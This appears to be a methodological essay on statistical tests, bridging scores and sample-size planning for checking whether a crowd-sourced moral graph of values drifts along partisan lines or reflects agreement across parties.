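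Religion is also hard to separate from ideology because each can influence the other. People may become conservative because of their faith, or choose a congregation that suits their politics. Age is simpler because a person's politics can't affect it. Age mattered much more than politics in Petrova and colleagues' study, so it would be worth checking whether a party gap in a moral graph is mainly a gap between generations.

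Education is harder to interpret. Suppose graduates in both parties favor moves toward care, and the party gap vanishes after the model controls for having a degree. A defender of the graph could say that education helps people recognize a moral improvement, and a critic could reply that universities pass on liberal morality. The adjusted δ would be the same either way, so researchers should report the unadjusted gap first and describe each adjusted one as a comparison between people who share that trait.

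## Telling a partisan direction from agreement across parties

The vote model estimates how strongly each party leans toward care and fairness. Researchers still have to decide whether those estimates count as agreement between parties, because several different voting patterns can produce the same arrows in a graph.

It helps to compare the parties on a single figure that yes-saying can't inflate. Suppose half of a party's votes are on forward stories, which move from a binding value to an individualizing one, and half are on matching backward stories. A vote favors the individualizing value if the rater says yes to a forward story or doesn't say yes to a backward one. Someone who says yes to everything therefore favors the individualizing value half the time. A party's share of favoring votes is 50% plus its direction *d*, which is half the difference between its yes rates on forward and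 backward stories.

The table gives invented shares for four patterns, with the result that would establish each one.

| Pattern | Democrats | Republicans | What the votes have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forward, equal strength | 66% | 66% | Each party passes alone (intersection–union test), and the gap is smaller than a set margin (equivalence test) |
| Both forward, unequal strength | 75% | 57% | Each party passes alone, and the gap is clearly not zero |
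| One party only | 75% | 50% | One party passes alone, and an equivalence test puts the other close to 50% |
| Opposite directions | 75% | 40% | Each party passes alone, but in opposite directions (Gail–Simon test) |

The first two patterns show agreement across parties, and the last two show a partisan direction. If the parties are the same size, more than 57% of all votes in every row favor the individualizing value, so any of these patterns could produce a graph full of forward arrows. The first two have the same combined share, 66%.

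### Each party has to pass alone

The intersection–union test finds agreement only if each party passes its own test. As Berger (2016) explains in *Intersection-Union Tests*, the method suits a null hypothesis that is a union of several possibilities. Here, the null hypothesis is that Democrats have no forward direction or Republicans have none. Rejecting it requires rejecting both possibilities, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two parties' p-values.

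Researchers don't have to correct for running two tests. If Republicans really have no direction, the procedure can find agreement by mistake only when the Republican votes pass by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time, however strongly Democrats lean. But requiring both parties to pass means the procedure misses real agreement more often. If each party has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, both will pass only 64% of the time.

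In an invented example, each party casts 150 independent votes, 75 on forward stories and 75 on backward ones. Republicans say yes to 49 forward stories and 38 backward ones. Their 49 yes votes on forward stories and 37 no votes on backward ones add up to 86 votes (57%) in favor of the individualizing value. If Republicans had no direction, the probability of 86 or more such votes would be 0.043. Among Democrats, 113 votes (75%) favor the individualizing value, and the corresponding probability is less than one in a million.

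Both parties pass, but the p-value for agreement is 0.043, which comes from the weaker result, the Republican one. Another 10,000 Democratic votes would not lower it. If one Republican vote had gone the other way, p would have been 0.060 and the test would have failed.

A test on the combined votes does not show whether the parties agree. It would be highly significant here, where 199 of 300 votes favor the individualizing value, but it would also be significant (p < 0.001) if only 45% of Republican votes favored that value.

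The votes in a real study would not be independent. If 50 Republicans cast the 150 votes, three each, the standard error would be 22% larger, as estimated from Maurer and colleagues' data, and the Republican p-value would rise from 0.043 to about 0.08.

Votes on the same pair of values also tend to resemble each other. If the 150 votes covered ten pairs, with 15 votes on each, a correlation of just 0.1 within pairs would raise the standard error by 55% and the p-value to about 0.13. Democrats would still pass the test easily in both cases, but the evidence for agreement would no longer be statistically significant, even though the percentages stayed the same.

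### A missing gap is not agreement

A non-significant gap between the parties does not show that they agree. Suppose that 20 of 30 Democratic votes favor the individualizing value, compared with 14 of 30 Republican votes. The gap is 20 percentage points, but it is not significant (p = 0.11). Its 90% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the data are compatible with almost no gap and with a very large one. Most of the Republican votes also did not favor the individualizing value.

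Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare groups of patients. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns that a nonsignificant result within a group doesn't show that two treatments work equally well there. It also warns against concluding that two groups differ because only one has a significant result.

With a moral graph, the second mistake would be to announce a partisan direction too early. Suppose that 90 of 150 Democratic votes favor the individualizing value (60%, p = 0.009), compared with 82 of 150 Republican votes (55%, p = 0.14). Only the Democratic result is statistically significant, but the gap between the parties is about five points and could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Both parties may have the same modest preference for that value.

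An equivalence test requires evidence that the parties are alike. Researchers choose a margin before they see the votes, such as 10 points, and start from the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a Democratic lead of 10 points or more and one to rule out a Republican lead of that size. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval for the gap falling entirely inside the margin.

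In the example with 150 votes per party, the gap was 18 points, with an interval from 9 to 27. The parties therefore failed the equivalence test, and the gap was clearly not zero. This is the second pattern, in which both parties lean the same way but one leans more strongly.

Showing equal strength would require almost identical results from the two parties. If both had come out at 66%, the interval for the difference would have run from −9 to 9 points, just inside the margin, and a gap of two points would have been enough to push it outside.

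Passing an equivalence test does not by itself show a shared drift, because two parties with no direction would also pass. Equivalence testing is also useful for the third pattern, where researchers have to show that one party's share is close to 50%. If "close" means between 45% and 55%, 150 votes are too few to show this, because even a party that split exactly evenly would have an interval from 43% to 57%.

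### When the parties pull in opposite directions

A treatment may help one group of patients more than another, or it may help one group and harm the other. According to *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014), Peto named the first a quantitative interaction and the second a qualitative interaction in 1982. The ordinary test for a difference between the groups' effects can't distinguish the two, so the statisticians Gail and Simon devised a test for qualitative interaction in 1985. For two groups, its null hypothesis is that both effects are positive or both are negative (*Sex differences in cancer mechanisms*).

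*The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, gives the formula. For each group, researchers divide the effect by its standard error and square the result. They add up the squares separately for groups with positive effects and groups with negative effects, and take the smaller total, Q. With two groups that point in opposite directions, the p-value is the one-sided p-value of the weaker effect. The test therefore works like the intersection–union test, except that the two parties' effects must be significant in opposite directions.

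Suppose that 75% of Democratic votes favor the individualizing value but only 44% of Republican votes do. The Democratic share is 25 points above an even split, with a standard error of 3.5, and the Republican share is 6 points below it, with a standard error of 4.1. Dividing each difference by its standard error and squaring the result gives about 52 for Democrats and 2.2 for Republicans. Q is the smaller of these, 2.2, and p is 0.07. The 31-point gap clearly shows that the parties differ, but the votes don't quite show that Republicans lean the other way.

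A trial that Bayman and colleagues reanalyzed produced a similar result. Surgeons cooled some patients slightly during operations for a burst blood vessel in the brain. Among men, 69% of cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The effect of cooling differed significantly between the sexes (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test gave no good evidence that cooling was worse for women (p > 0.2).

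Bayman and colleagues then used Bayesian statistics to calculate how likely a reversal was. They put the probability at 16% before looking at the data and at 64% afterward. But when they counted only effects that would matter to a doctor, equivalent to an improvement from 65% to 75%, the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other fell to almost zero. Researchers studying a moral graph could likewise decide in advance how strong a backward direction must be to count as real opposition.

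In *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients*, Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues advise doctors to disbelieve most apparent reversals, since later trials have usually failed to reproduce them. This advice may be too strict for politics, because doctors seldom have reason to expect a drug to help men and harm women, but some psychological research suggests that conservatives rank loyalty and authority above care. A surprising reversal in one set of stories would still need a second study.

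Failing to find opposition between the parties is also weak evidence that they agree. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the standard tests for reversals as biased and "not very powerful". If the Gail–Simon test finds no significant reversal, the parties may still disagree, and only the intersection–union test can show that they share a direction.

### How often a third value turns up by chance

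The Meaning Alignment Institute's search for a third value counted cases in which a Republican who had chosen value A and a Democrat who had chosen value B both judged value C wiser. One such case needs only one willing voter from each party. Suppose that just 30% of Republicans accept the move from A to C, and that seven of them vote on it. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92

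So a search of this kind would nearly always find a Republican who accepts an edge that most Republicans reject. By the same calculation, a search for Republicans who reject the edge would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. One could therefore also find many instances of disagreement in the same votes.

The actual search was somewhat stricter because the Republican also had to have chosen value A. If only two of the seven had chosen it, the chance would drop to 51%. If the Democrats were equally reluctant to move from B to C, and two of them had chosen B, each possible third value would have a 26% chance of producing a case. A graph with 20 possible third values would then yield about five cases, even though 70% of each party rejected the moves.

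A better measure would have both parties judge both moves and report the lowest of the four acceptance rates. In an invented example, 70% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats accept the move from A to C, while 65% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats accept the move from B to C. The lowest rate is 45%, so C doesn't unite the parties. The original search would almost certainly have counted it, because a 45% acceptance rate gives a 98% chance that at least one of seven Democrats will accept.

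The lowest of the four acceptance rates will tend to be too low when few people vote. If 60% of each party accepted each move, and each rate came from seven votes, the lowest observed rate would average only 41%. Researchers should therefore take the rates from the vote model, which pulls estimates based on few votes toward the average.

Researchers should also write both moves in both orders and use the lowest of the four directions instead of the lowest yes rate. They could estimate a chance baseline by randomly swapping the labels "forward" and "backward" within each matched pair of stories and counting how many third values still appear to win over both parties. If the real count is 12 and the swapped data usually give 3 or 4, the agreement is more than chance.

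### Rewarding support from both sides

Designers of online deliberation have worked on the same problem under the name "bridging". The simplest bridging score is the lowest approval rate in any group. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used this score and a second method in discussions among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. Each resulting joint statement had support from at least 84% of participants on every side. That figure is far more informative than a count of cases in which one Israeli and one Palestinian agreed.

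Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's comments, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, each group's rate is

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

The added numbers keep a group with very few votes from having an extreme rate. The product is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority, because it is low if even one small group is united against a comment.

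Suppose seven Democrats and seven Republicans vote on each of two upgrade stories. Six Democrats and two Republicans accept the first story, and four from each party accept the second. Both stories get 8 of 14 votes, so a majority rule treats them alike. The Polis scores are

first story: 7/9 × 3/9 ≈ 0.26

second story: 5/9 × 5/9 ≈ 0.31

The lowest approval rates are further apart, at 29% and 57%. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the two scores are closely correlated in real Polis data.

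The lowest group approval rate and the Polis product can disagree when the groups differ in size. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) considers a population that splits 70% to 30%, where 60% of everyone approves a comment. The lowest rate peaks when 60% of each group approves, which gives a Polis product of 0.36. But the product rises to 0.43 when the whole minority and only 43% of the majority approve. A study that recruits far more Democrats than Republicans should therefore use the lowest rate.

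Blair and colleagues also object to judging a comment by a single division into groups. They propose splitting participants by how they voted on a second comment, scoring the first comment across that split, then repeating this for every other comment and averaging the scores. For a moral graph, this method could reveal edges that unite Republicans and Democrats but divide religious people from secular ones. It would need many more votes per person than the trial's three, because two raters can be compared only on stories they both judged.

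### A shared term and a viewpoint term

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced its model under the feature's original name. Applied to upgrade stories, it would be

predicted vote = μ + iᵣ + iₜ + fᵣfₜ

where 1 is a yes and 0 is any other answer. The term μ is the general tendency to say yes, and iᵣ is how lenient rater r is. The shared term, iₜ, is story t's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The viewpoint term, fᵣfₜ, is positive if the rater and the story lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways.

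The Community Notes model learns whichever viewpoints best account for differences in how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. It is given no labels for who is liberal or conservative. If opposing sides disagree about a note, the note gets a large viewpoint term and a small shared term. The system decides whether to show a note mainly by its shared term, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.40. The fitting procedure also penalizes shared terms five times as heavily as viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where it can.

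This approach would help with the trial's uneven audiences. Suppose 12 Democrats and 3 Republicans judge a story, and 9 of the Democrats and 1 of the Republicans say yes. The overall rate is 67%, but the midpoint between the parties' rates (75% and 33%) is 54%. Leaving aside the penalties and differences in leniency, μ + iₜ would equal that midpoint, because the model attributes the rest of the approval to the story's one-sided audience.

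A high shared term doesn't guarantee that both sides approve. If 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans accept one story, and 60% of each party accept another, both stories have the same shared term because their midpoints are both 60%. To guard against this, the current Community Notes system also requires a note's viewpoint factor to be below 0.5 in size, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Konya and colleagues similarly marked down statements that leaned to one side. For a moral graph, researchers could subtract the size of the viewpoint term from the midpoint, which gives the acceptance rate in the less favorable party, 40% for the first story and 60% for the second.

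The trial has too little data to learn raters' viewpoints from their votes. Each moral graph rater casts three votes, whereas the 7,544 people in Twitter's pilot submitted about 160,000 ratings, or 21 each on average. Researchers could instead set the viewpoint term fᵣ to +1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans, which leaves only the story's terms and the rater's leniency to estimate.

This model only partly corrects for yes-saying. Konya and colleagues explain that μ captures the general tendency to agree and iᵣ each person's own tendency. But some stories are easier to agree with than others, perhaps because they are warmer or vaguer. If that makes both parties more likely to say yes, the extra approval goes into the shared term and looks like a bipartisan judgment about wisdom.

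Stories in both orders can separate the two. Suppose the shared term is 0.20 for the forward story and 0.14 for its backward counterpart. Both terms suggest agreement across parties, but for opposite directions. The parties' shared preference for the individualizing value is half the difference between the terms, which is only 0.03, or three points.

### Why the designers did without bridging

The Meaning Alignment Institute calls bridging mathematics interesting but unnecessary for a moral graph, since few raters thought the graph's edges should be reversed. But this lack of opposition doesn't show that raters supported the edges' direction.

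Klingefjord and colleagues have a more principled objection, that bridging would discard what people have learned. This applies to bridging between values, but the same mathematics can be used on votes about moves from one value to another. Even if very few people wrote a particular card, most Republicans and most Democrats may agree, after reading a story, that someone who adopted it became wiser. Requiring both parties to approve the move would not exclude that card.

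They also complain that bridging rewards vagueness. In an earlier project that used Polis to write principles for a chatbot, one of the top-ranked principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* provides some evidence against this as a general rule. It compared ambiguity with bridging in four Polis datasets and found either no correlation or a negative one.

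A better argument against bridging is that it gives each party a veto. If one party fails to recognize a real moral improvement, a graph that requires both parties' approval will leave it out. The designers may reasonably reject that requirement, but they could still publish a bridging score beside each edge. Readers would then know which edges both parties support, and a developer could decide whether to use the others.

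### What agreement can't show

Even strong agreement between Republicans and Democrats may reflect a shared culture. The *Online Appendix for “Varieties of Values”*, by Jung and Clifford, compares how strongly American liberals and conservatives who held a given value saw it as a moral matter. Across 21 values, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.77. Care had the highest average in both pilot samples. A graph in which both parties move toward care might therefore show what Americans have in common, whether or not either party has corrected a mistake.

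Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their American results may not carry over to countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. Repeating the study there, with translated stories and each country's own political divisions, would help test this. American culture would be the likelier explanation for the forward direction if it appeared only in the United States, and a much weaker one if it appeared everywhere. Even then, the direction could reflect a bias that people in all these countries share.

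The parties may also agree because the same story persuaded both. Stray reports that the language models in Potter and colleagues' experiment moved people of all political orientations toward Biden.

Suppose better writing in the forward stories adds five points to *d* in each party. In the example with 150 votes per party, the Republicans' *d* was about seven points. Without the better writing it would be about two, and they would no longer pass. An equivalence test could not detect the problem, because the writing affected both parties equally.

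Researchers could check whether the way the stories are written produces the agreement by asking some raters to compare the two cards without a story. If raters from both parties still favored the individualizing card, the writing couldn't be the whole explanation. If the agreement disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because raters might have lost information they needed. Klingefjord and colleagues found that judging which value is wiser is difficult without a story.

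Agreement across parties also doesn't make a judgment correct. In the 1950s, large majorities of both American parties disapproved of interracial marriage. If they had voted on a story about someone who came to share that disapproval, their votes could have passed the intersection–union test and earned a high bridging score. According to Taylor, whether such a change is a gain depends on what mistake the person corrected, and counting votes can't show that, however many parties the voters belong to.

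## How large a study would need to be, and how to run it

A small study could easily miss whichever of the four patterns the votes follow. A study's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces this convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect.

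Let p be the share of a party's votes that favor the individualizing value. The number of independent votes it takes to tell p from an even split is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If p is 60%, each party has to cast 194 votes. Detecting a gap between 60% in one party and 70% in the other takes about 356 votes from each, because both shares are uncertain. Agreement also takes more than 194, since both parties have to pass. For an 80% chance that both do, each needs a power of about 89%, which takes 254 votes.

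Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper limits, because significant results are more likely to be published. For a moral graph, a 60% share of the votes is already a large effect, because a majority rule exaggerates preferences. With 15 votes per story, that share would produce a graph in which 79% of the edges run forward. A developer might reasonably worry about a share of 55%, but detecting that would take about 780 votes per party.

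### Votes on the same story

These figures assume independent votes. Correlated votes on the same story multiply the number needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as several votes from one rater do. Here m is the number of votes a party casts on each story, and ρ is the correlation between those votes. With 15 votes per story and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4, so the 194 votes become 466, the 254 become 610 and the 356 become 855.

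Nobody has published this correlation for upgrade stories. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* describes the same problem in medicine, where planners have to assume a value because good estimates are rare. The assumed value matters because a correlation of 0.05 would give a multiplier of 1.7, while 0.2 would give 3.8. Spreading the votes over more stories reduces the effect of a wrong guess. With five votes per story, the multiplier at a correlation of 0.1 is only 1.4.

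Measuring the party gap takes fewer than 855 votes per party if Republicans and Democrats judge the same stories, because a story that persuades everyone raises both parties' shares without changing the gap. If votes on a story have a correlation of 0.1 within a party and 0.08 across parties, the multiplier for the gap is 1 + 14 × 0.1 − 15 × 0.08 = 1.2, so about 430 votes per party are enough.

### Why more voters can't replace more values

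Extra votes on the same stories eventually stop helping. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) covers trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment and can't add more groups. One such trial was meant to detect a rise in breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. If the correlation within teams was 0.005, 22 women per team would give the trial 80% power, but if it was 0.07, no number of women would be enough. In that case, the smallest increase the trial could reliably detect was about 12 percentage points.

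Their check is that the number of groups must exceed the number of independent observations required, multiplied by the correlation. For a moral graph, that product is 194 × 0.1 = 19.4, so the study needs at least 20 stories. With exactly 20, each party would have to cast 291 votes on each story, or 5,820 in all. With 25 stories, 32 votes per party on each story are enough (800 in all), and with 40 stories, nine are enough (360 in all).

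Even 40 stories may be too few if they reuse the same cards. Two values with the same label can differ greatly in appeal, so a handful of purity cards would represent purity poorly. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) provide some evidence of this in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*. They showed 1,598 British and 2,375 American respondents pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, drawn at random from a set of 74, and asked which act was worse. The foundation that an act violated explained only 37% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States.

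The table gives approximate power for one party under invented assumptions. The true share is 60% for typical cards, and every card in a group appears equally often. The appeal of individual cards varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.1 between votes on the same pair.

| Binding values | Individualizing values | Power with 1,000 independent votes | Power with 10,000 independent votes |
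|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 41% | 44% |
| 12 | 30 | 60% | 65% |
| 30 | 30 | 80% | 87% |
| 40 | 40 | 88% | 95% |

With six binding values (loyalty, authority and purity), collecting ten times as many votes raises statistical power by only three percentage points. Adding individualizing values (care and fairness) hardly helps either. Even with unlimited votes and individualizing values, power would be only 51%, because the six binding values might be unusually weak or strong for reasons unrelated to their foundation.

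### Setting the numbers by simulation

Ready-made sample-size multipliers exist for many designs, including some with three levels of grouping, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. They fit a moral graph badly because its groups overlap. Each vote involves a rater, a story and two cards, all of which also appear in other votes. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests simulation when samples are small or when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and both could happen here.

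Researchers would first choose the number of values in each group, the number of stories, the number of raters and the votes per rater. A computer then draws an appeal for every card, a persuasiveness for every story and a set of habits for every rater, and uses the vote model to generate a yes or no for each vote. It also mislabels cards at the coders' likely error rate. The researchers run their planned analysis on these artificial votes and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The share of runs that give a significant result is the study's power. They should then repeat the simulations with the true direction set to zero. If significant results appear much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is faulty and collecting more data won't fix it.

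Based on the table, a study could start with 40 binding and 40 individualizing values, which would give both parties roughly an 80% chance of passing. This assumes 1,000 independent votes per party. If each rater casts six votes with a correlation of 0.24, as implied by Maurer and colleagues' data on offensive comments, each party would need 2,200 votes from about 370 raters to match that. The real correlation is probably lower, because a habit of saying yes cancels out when a rater sees equal numbers of forward and backward stories. Blumenau and Lauderdale asked each person for six judgments, so that number is feasible for short texts, but upgrade stories take longer to read.

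The simulation also needs a plausible party gap, and here the evidence points both ways. When Blumenau and Lauderdale compared how American liberals and conservatives ranked the concrete acts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. When they used the same method on the abstract statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, it was 0.35. An upgrade story is concrete, while the cards beside it are fairly abstract, so the gap could be small or large. With 80 values and 370 raters per party, a study would have about a 97% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 70%, but only about 46% for a gap between 60% and 65%. (Both figures assume that each card's extra appeal to one party has a standard deviation of 0.3.)

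### What the 2023 trial could have detected

The trial collected at most 1,500 votes, or 750 per party if there were no political independents, and only votes on cross-group pairs are relevant to the drift. If 24% of the 71 candidate edges were cross-group, as in the invented graph of 100 edges, and every vote was on a candidate edge, each party would have cast 180 votes on 17 cross-group pairs. After correcting for shared stories, those 180 votes would be equivalent to about 92 independent votes.

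With 92 votes, the trial would have 80% power only if a party's share were at least 64%. To detect a difference between the parties with the same power, the gap would have to be about 19 points, such as 60% against 79%. Seventeen pairs are also fewer than the 20 that Hemming and colleagues' check requires, so a larger crowd could not have raised the power for a 60% share to 80%.

These estimates are generous because they ignore reused cards and the lack of stories in both orders. A drift in the 2023 data would therefore have to be very large to be convincing, and finding none would show little. Enlarging the graph would help more than adding participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute has proposed a global run with 100 cases instead of 3, which could supply far more binding values. It would cost at least $50,000 for participants and computing.

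### Running the study

The team should settle its coding rules, then label every card and publish the labels before collecting any votes. If too few cards express binding values (loyalty, authority or purity), the team can interview more people about questions that tend to bring up those values. Choosing cards to balance the groups doesn't bias the result, as long as nobody chooses them by how well they are likely to do in the voting.

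The team then draws pairs without regard to direction. Random pairs would include some that make no sense, so the team can first ask readers whether two cards address the same kind of choice, without asking which is wiser, and draw only from pairs that do. If every card appears in two pairs, no popular card can dominate. Blumenau and Lauderdale drew two foundations before drawing an act for each, which kept the foundations equally common even though they had 26 descriptions of care violations and only 9 of purity violations. They also randomly varied whether the wrongdoer was a man or a woman, and a team could do the same with the narrators of upgrade stories. With 80 pairs and a story for each order, the study would have 160 stories and about 14 votes from each party on each story.

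Next, the team recruits equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Splitting 740 raters 555 to 185 would give only three-quarters as much information about the party gap as an even split. Independents can take part as a separate group, and weights can restore the parties' real proportions in national estimates. Raters don't need to have written the cards, so a separate group can complete the interview, which took up much of the original procedure.

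Before the first vote, the team posts a dated public plan, called a preregistration. It specifies one main test, which here should be whether each party separately favors the individualizing values. The team also sets in advance the number of raters, the reasons for excluding anyone, the treatment of "not sure" answers, and the analysis code, already tested on simulated votes. Fixing the number of raters matters because a team that checks its results after each fifth of the votes, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will get a false positive about 14% of the time. Such plans are practical in this field, as van Leeuwen (2024) shows with a preregistered study of moral values and politics that included 518 Americans, 552 Danes and 353 Dutch participants.

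### Every reasonable coding

Even a preregistered analysis depends on choices that another team could reasonably make differently. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat the main analysis under every defensible combination of those choices and report all the results. For a moral graph, liberty could count as individualizing or as neither individualizing nor binding. The threshold for assigning a label could be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The labels could come from the liberal coders, the conservative coders or all of them, and "not sure" answers could be counted as refusals or excluded. Together these choices make 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses.

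In a hypothetical result, both parties favor the individualizing values in 30 of the 36 analyses. All six exceptions use the conservative coders' labels and leave liberty out. The drift would then depend on whether autonomy counts as fairness and on who decides what the cards mean, which readers couldn't learn from a single p-value. Because the team chose its pairs using one set of labels, it should include some borderline cards, or the alternative codings will have too few votes.

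All 36 analyses use the same votes, so 30 results that agree are not 30 independent confirmations. To get one p-value for the whole set, researchers can take the median direction across the 36 analyses, shuffle the coders' complete score sheets among the cards, and see how often the shuffled data produce a median at least as large. They should settle the list of analysis options in advance and leave out unreasonable ones, which could make a solid result look fragile.

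The 36 analyses need no further correction if the team keeps to its main test and doesn't replace it with whichever version looks best. Testing separate questions does require a correction. Suppose the team tests all six pairings of a binding foundation with an individualizing one and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each by six, and only the smallest stays below 0.05. Holm's method, which Naqvi and colleagues also mention, multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't below 0.05. Here the results are 0.024, 0.045 and 0.08, so two pairings pass. Holm's method protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni does and is never less powerful.

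Detecting a 60% share in six such tests at the strictest threshold takes 300 independent votes per party for each pairing, or 1,800 in all, and enough cards for every foundation. Most teams should therefore treat the pairings as exploratory.

### Repeating the study in other countries

Repeating the study abroad can also help show whether the drift toward care and fairness reflects liberal morality or learning that everyone can share. Castilla-Estévez found that the link between politics and moral foundations was weaker in countries with more traditional, group-oriented values. The gap between left and right should therefore shrink in those countries if the drift mainly reflects liberal morality, while both sides should favor care and fairness there too if it reflects shared learning.

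The safest comparison is between people in the same country. A team can ask whether people on the left and right in Poland both favor one group of values without assuming that a Polish conservative resembles an American one. Castilla-Estévez points out that politics in formerly communist countries often divides nationalist and socialist positions from liberal and globalist ones, that religion shapes the divide in Israel and many Muslim countries, and that Philippine politics centers on leaders more than ideas. A party gap therefore measures something different in each of these places, which makes its size hard to compare between countries. A team should use the main political division in each country and also ask people to place themselves on a left-right scale.

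Comparing the size of the direction between countries requires equivalent materials in each. Blumenau and Lauderdale changed wording such as "trash" to "rubbish" for British respondents and removed five descriptions that weren't realistic in both countries. For values cards, coders in each country should label the translations independently, and the comparison should use only cards that get the same label in every country. A second set of cards, written from local interviews, would show whether the result depends on starting from American values.

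If the study also compares people's scores on a moral foundations questionnaire, the team has to check that the questions work alike in each country, a property called measurement invariance. It fits one statistical model to all the countries and adds restrictions in steps, checking each time whether the model fits clearly worse:

- The same questions belong to the same foundations in every country. Without this, the scores have no common meaning.
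- Each question is equally closely tied to its foundation. Researchers can then compare how strongly the scores predict votes.
- People who care equally about a foundation give the same average answer to each question. Only then can researchers say that one country cares more about purity than another.

A question about chastity could fail the last check in a country where most people endorse chastity out of social custom, even those who otherwise care little about purity. If only a few questions fail, researchers can let those differ between countries and rely on the rest. The American study needs the same checks, because Castilla-Estévez notes that critics have found such problems with the standard questionnaire across racial and religious groups. Every country should use the same questionnaire, since the political differences were larger with the standard 30-question version than with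 other scales.

The number of countries limits a study just as the number of values does. Three countries with thousands of raters each could show whether the same direction appears in all three, but not whether individualism explains any difference, because the countries also differ in wealth, religion and much else. Castilla-Estévez could examine culture only by combining samples from 89 countries, and a moral graph study with that aim would need dozens of countries.
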